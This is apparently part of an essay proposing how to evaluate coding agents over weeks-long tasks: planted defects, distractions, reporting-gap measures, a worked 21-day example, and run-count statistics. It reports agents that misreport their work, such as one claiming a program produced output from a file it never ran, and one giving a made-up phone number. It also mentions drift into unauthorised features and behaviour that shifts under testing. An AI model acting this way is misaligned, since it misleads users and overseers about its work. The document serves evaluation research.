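A check on an agent's work needs to state the expected output and compare the actual output with it, because faults don't always produce an error message. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system, written by an agent, in which many faults produced none. In one case, a multiplication instruction ignored one of its numbers, which gave the wrong position in a list. The code that stored values and the code that read them back both used the wrong position, so a test that stored a value and read it back would have passed. Faults of this kind appeared only when data reached code the agent hadn't written, or when there was a separately calculated value to compare it with.

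Real software can supply such checks. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) uses tests that came with later fixes to the same software, and the agent's instructions don't mention the faults those tests detect. Evaluators could do the same over three weeks if they based the project on a real product's history.

Each round of checks should also repeat the checks from earlier rounds. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend existing software through a series of dependent milestones. The agents added features at a steady rate but failed to keep the old ones working, and unrepaired faults eventually stalled the work.

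Evidence on how often to check is limited. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses a set of failed runs in which the fatal error typically occurred 18% of the way through and the symptom appeared after a further 67% of the run. In a 21-day run, those proportions would put the error on day 4 and the symptom on day 18, so even weekly checks could save a lot of wasted work. But most of those runs were short, with a median of 5.5 steps between error and symptom, and locating an error depends partly on judgment. On the longer runs, the study's location for the error was within one step of the dataset's original label only 45% of the time.

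### Planted defects, a change and a distraction

Evaluators should plant a few defects early, because a defect planted in the last week has little time to spread. As in OverclaimBench, they should confirm in advance that the agent's model can recognise each defect when it sees the relevant files. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a way to plant defects without altering the agent. Software placed between the agent and its tools can return an error, delay a reply or change an output at a chosen call, so the same fault occurs in every run under the same conditions. Some runs should have no planted defects, since the defects will lower the agent's score.

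One authorised change tests whether the agent follows new instructions. *SWE-Shift* (2026) has two sensible rules for its 120 scenarios. Ignoring the change must be able to spoil otherwise good work, and there must still be at least one way to finish the task. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) adds a useful control by giving some agents all the requirements at the start and others the same requirements in instalments. Both groups begin with the same code and face the same final tests, so a harder final task can't explain worse results with instalments.

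The distraction should resemble the authorised change but come from someone without authority. For example, a sales manager might leave a note in a shared folder praising a rival's chat feature. The agent may mention the note to its user but shouldn't build the feature.

### Testing the whole and reading the report

From the first week, evaluators should also try to use the assembled product as a customer would. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user that a new search would show everything. A test of the service alone would have passed, but the search page still requested 100 results each time, which overrode the new default.

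*DeliverBench* (2026) similarly scores progress and delivery separately. It saves and grades what the agent submits at each stage, then grades the final package, including whether its files are consistent with one another. An early mistake that the agent later repairs lowers the grade for that stage but not for the final package.

After the run, evaluators compare the final report with the log. *AgentSWE* counts a report as unsupported only if the records contradict it, so failing a hidden test isn't enough. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

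That rule is fair to an agent that couldn't have known about a fault, but a sincere mistake will still harm the user. Evaluators should count contradicted claims and false claims separately. They should also list what an honest report would have to mention, such as tests that still fail, and count how many of those items the agent's report leaves out.

### The measures

In the table, N is the current number of requirements, R is the number the agent reports as done and V is the number the independent checks confirm. A journey is a complete use of the product, such as booking an appointment and receiving a reminder.

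| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Overrun | (actual − baseline) / baseline |
| Forecast ratio | actual time or cost / forecast |
| Reported progress | R / N |
| Verified progress | V / N |
| Reporting gap | reported progress − verified progress |
| First-pass quality | requirements that passed when first reported done / requirements reported done |
| Discovery delay | time the agent found a defect, or the end of the run − time it first used the faulty material |
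| Spread of a defect | verified progress with the defect corrected − verified progress with it left in |
| Uptake of a change | changed requirements met in their new form / changed requirements |
| Drift | changes to the work that serve no authorised purpose / all changes after the distraction |
| Integration rate | journeys that work / journeys tested |
| Test gap | pass rate on the agent's own tests − pass rate on independent checks of the same requirements |
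| Overclaim rate | claims the log contradicts / claims the log can settle |

A reporting gap of zero doesn't prove that a report is accurate. If an agent wrongly reports ten requirements as done and forgets to report ten others that it has finished, the mistakes cancel out. Evaluators should publish both kinds of mistake alongside the gap. Drift is the crudest measure because it gives a one-line edit the same weight as a new subsystem. When evaluators use it, they should also inspect any unauthorised work left in the product.

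### A 21-day example

Suppose an agent has 21 days to build a booking system for a chain of clinics, with 200 requirements and 12 customer journeys. Evaluators check the work every week.

| | Day 7 | Day 14 | Day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported done | 100 (50%) | 180 (90%) | 200 (100%) |
| Verified | 85 (42.5%) | 140 (70%) | 190 (95%) |
| Reporting gap | 7.5 points | 20 points | 5 points |
| Working journeys | 0 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

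On day 14 the agent reports 180 of the 200 requirements as done, but the checks confirm only 140, a gap of 20 percentage points (90% − 70%). The agent would finish on day 16 at the second week's reported pace, but just after the deadline at the verified pace of 55 requirements a week.

Only three journeys work on day 14, about as many as one would expect. A journey that depends on four requirements, each with an independent 70% chance of being met, has a 24% chance of working.

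Other measures help to explain the gap. The agent's own tests pass for 171 of the 180 requirements it reported (95%), but the independent checks pass for only 78%, a test gap of 17 points. Saved copies show that 126 of the 180 were right when the agent first reported them, a first-pass quality of 0.70. The agent has since repaired 14 of the other 54.

The evaluators planted five defects in code that the agent first used on day 2. It found three of them, on days 3, 5 and 16, after delays of 1, 3 and 14 days. It never found the other two, so their delays were at least 19 days each. The median delay across all five is 14 days, while the average for only the defects it found would be six. To measure how much the defect found on day 16 had affected later work, the evaluators restart copies of the agent from day 2 with that defect corrected. If the copies average 165 verified requirements on day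 14, the defect had reduced the original run's total by 25 requirements, or 12.5 points.

On day 10, the user replaced ten requirements because the clinics wanted reminders by text message instead of by phone. By the end, the agent had met nine of the ten new requirements, so uptake was 90%. After the sales manager's note on day 12, the agent made 160 changes, eight of which went into an unauthorised chat feature, so drift was 5%.

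The agent had forecast 12 days, but the work is still unfinished on day 21. Its forecast ratio is therefore at least 1.75, and it would be wrong to record the run as "on schedule". Whether 95% is good enough depends on which journeys fail. A clinic might manage without printed receipts but not without a way to cancel appointments.

### The price of rare failures

One run like this can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. If a failure occurs in a share p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all miss it is

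(1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, the chance of not seeing it in 20 runs is 0.95^20, or 36%. Evaluators need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and 299 runs if it occurs in only 1% of runs. Twenty runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

Measuring an agent's failure rate takes more runs than observing a single failure. If three of 59 runs fail, the estimated rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. Reliably telling an agent that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 10% would take about 435 runs of each.

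Repeating one project is also no substitute for testing the agent on different ones. Khanal and colleagues cite a customer-service benchmark on which GPT-4o succeeded on a single attempt 61% of the time and on all eight attempts 25% of the time. If the attempts had been independent and every task equally hard, the second figure would have been 2%. The agent evidently succeeded reliably on some tasks and often failed others, so 59 runs of the booking system would reveal little about how it would do on a payroll system.

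Evaluators can study a rare failure in fewer runs if they plant the defect that triggers it. Suppose a misleading file appears in one in ten ordinary runs, and the agent fails half the time when it does. The overall failure rate is 5%, so evaluators would need 59 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If they plant such a file in every run, five runs give a 97% chance. They would still need logs from ordinary runs to estimate how often such files appear.

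### Restarting from saved states

Evaluators can also save money by copying a run partway through and restarting from the copies. Sixty full runs of 21 days take 1,260 agent-days. Six full runs, each with ten extra copies that restart from day 14, take 546. This gives plenty of evidence about the third week but only six independent samples of the first two. If a failure that starts in those first two weeks affects 5% of runs, there is a 74% chance that none of the six has it.

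A bigger problem arises if evaluators start the agent from clean files that someone else prepared. In *ChainSWE* (2026), agents fix a series of bugs in one piece of software, starting each fix from either correct code or code containing their own earlier changes. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when starting from correct code and 36.5% when starting from their own changes. Clean starting points remove the accumulated errors that a long evaluation is meant to find. They can also reveal part of the answer, because finished first-stage work shows the agent how to divide up the task.

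Copies of the agent's own files avoid this bias but can introduce others. If evaluators copy only runs that reached day 14 in good condition, they will overestimate how well runs end in general. Rebuilding a state by repeating the agent's recorded actions can also go wrong. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) had to allow up to three attempts because small differences in timing could put the repeated actions out of step with the original run. A full copy of the machine is safer, but restoring it doesn't undo actions that affected the outside world, such as sending an email.

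Choosing the restart points with the highest predicted success tends to make predictions too optimistic, just as choosing the bridge with the lowest estimated cost does. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) predicted that 45% of restarts from selected points would succeed, and 39% of 240 real restarts did. The difference could be due to chance. Restarting still clearly beat letting the failing runs continue, which would have succeeded an estimated 26% of the time.

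Restarts are therefore best for finding causes but poor for estimating how often whole runs succeed. For example, Peng and colleagues report that none of the 71 SWE-Marathon runs in which the harness condensed the agent's history succeeded, against 8.9% of the others. Condensing may have caused the failures, or struggling agents may have produced longer histories that needed condensing. Restarting copies from just before that point, with and without the condensed history, would help to distinguish these explanations.

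### Other proposals

Peng and colleagues propose a way to tell whether long tasks are harder than the sum of their parts. Evaluators test each stage separately from a prepared starting point, multiply the success rates to get an expected rate for the whole task, and compare it with the rate in full runs:

horizon residual = ln(expected success / observed success)

If an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time, its expected success rate for all four is 41%. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is 1.41, meaning it succeeds about a quarter as often as expected. The residual shows that something about the long run hurts performance, but it doesn't identify the cause.

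This is a better way to study decline than a plain graph of success against length, but it would be hard to use on weeks of work. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of 20 stages, its expected success rate is about 1%, and measuring a shortfall from that would take hundreds of full runs. Work that lasts weeks also rarely has one fixed sequence of stages. Peng and colleagues suggest simulations for tasks that branch, but they found no study that had carried out their full procedure.

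Benchmarks with partial credit cost less because each run yields more information. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) divides each task into subtasks and grades them automatically. SWE-Milestone costs about $500 for a full evaluation of 98 milestones in seven software projects. The best agent scored 38.03% when it had to build on its own work, compared with more than 80% for leading models on separate milestones. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, but attempts average 27.2 million tokens. These benchmarks are more practical than the full protocol for comparing new models.

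Kapoor and colleagues take almost the opposite approach. They want evaluators to run one or a few long tasks in the real world, help the agent past incidental obstacles and study the logs closely. This can reveal failures that no benchmark designer had thought of, but they accept that it can't show which of two agents is better. The two approaches work well in sequence. An open-ended run might reveal a new kind of failure, which evaluators could then recreate in a repeatable test to measure how common it is.

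*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the protocol described here. It tested seven models on 36 long research tasks and used fixed rules to score how agents framed a problem, carried out the work and responded to feedback. Others are working on similar measures, but *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, finds no shared standard for scoring an agent's process. Until one exists, evaluators should publish raw counts so that others can recalculate the results under different definitions.

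### Whether checks change the agent's behaviour

Checks on a saved copy of the work shouldn't affect the agent, as long as nobody tells it the results. But asking the agent for a status report may prompt it to look for mistakes. Evaluators can instead read a progress file the agent already keeps, or ask a copy of the agent and then discard that copy.

Feeding the results back to the agent is a separate experimental condition. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites guidance from Anthropic that each new session should start with a list of which features pass and which fail. Such a list may well make the agent more reliable, and evaluators should test it if users will work that way. But the reporting gap measured in that condition would apply only to agents that get the list.

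The agent may also behave differently because it knows it is being tested. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the test because they think hiding one from leading models is increasingly hopeless, and success demonstrates the ability either way. That is a reasonable argument when measuring ability, but less so when measuring honesty. Their agent gave Apple a made-up phone number, and they suspect this may have been partly because it knew about the test. Evaluators could tell the agent about the test in only half of the runs and compare the reports. This would underestimate the effect if the agent guessed it was being tested in the other half.

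### Whether the cost is prohibitive

If each run cost just under $20,000, as Anthropic's compiler did, 59 runs would cost about $1.2 million. If each cost $1,000, as the iPhone app did, they would cost $59,000. Most of the $1,000 was avoidable, since developing and submitting the app cost about $25 and nearly all the rest went to an agent that kept checking whether Apple had approved it. Runs can also be done in parallel, so 59 three-week runs could finish in three weeks.

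Experts' time may be harder to find than computing time. If requirements need an expert to judge them, the evaluators can check a random sample. In the example, suppose they check 45 of the 180 requirements reported done and 35 pass. Their best estimate is that 140 of the 180 are done, with a 95% range of roughly 121 to 159. If the 20 unreported requirements are all unfinished, the reporting gap is between about 10 and 30 points. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the agent reports more requirements done than it has finished.

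Using lower-quality checks is riskier. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which an AI judge disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from tests written for the purpose and 32.4% of those from tests inherited from existing software. If the judge was right, the inherited tests would give about 65 wrong verdicts on 200 requirements, which is more than the entire gap of 40 on day 14.

Most evaluators can't afford 299 long runs, so they will have little direct evidence about failures that occur in 1% of runs. They should say so instead of treating 20 runs without a failure as reassurance.

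### Whether only the outcome matters

A user who wants a booking system may not care how many mistakes the agent made along the way. That is a good argument for scoring only the result when an easy-to-run test covers everything the user wants. For example, a computer-checked proof is just as good if agents made thousands of false starts before finding it.

Most work that takes weeks has no such test, and evaluators will see only a few runs of it. If two agents each meet 190 of 200 requirements, the one that found its errors later is probably more likely to fail on the next project.

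The outcome should still come first. Process measures can penalise an agent for working in an unfamiliar way. For example, an agent may have low first-pass quality because it explores several bad designs before choosing a good one. Evaluators therefore need to test the measures too, and can check whether a large reporting gap on day 14 predicts a worse product on day 21 in runs they didn't use to design the measure. If the gap doesn't improve a forecast based on verified progress alone, it shouldn't count against the agent's ability, though it would still matter to a user who has to decide on day 14 whether to book the launch.
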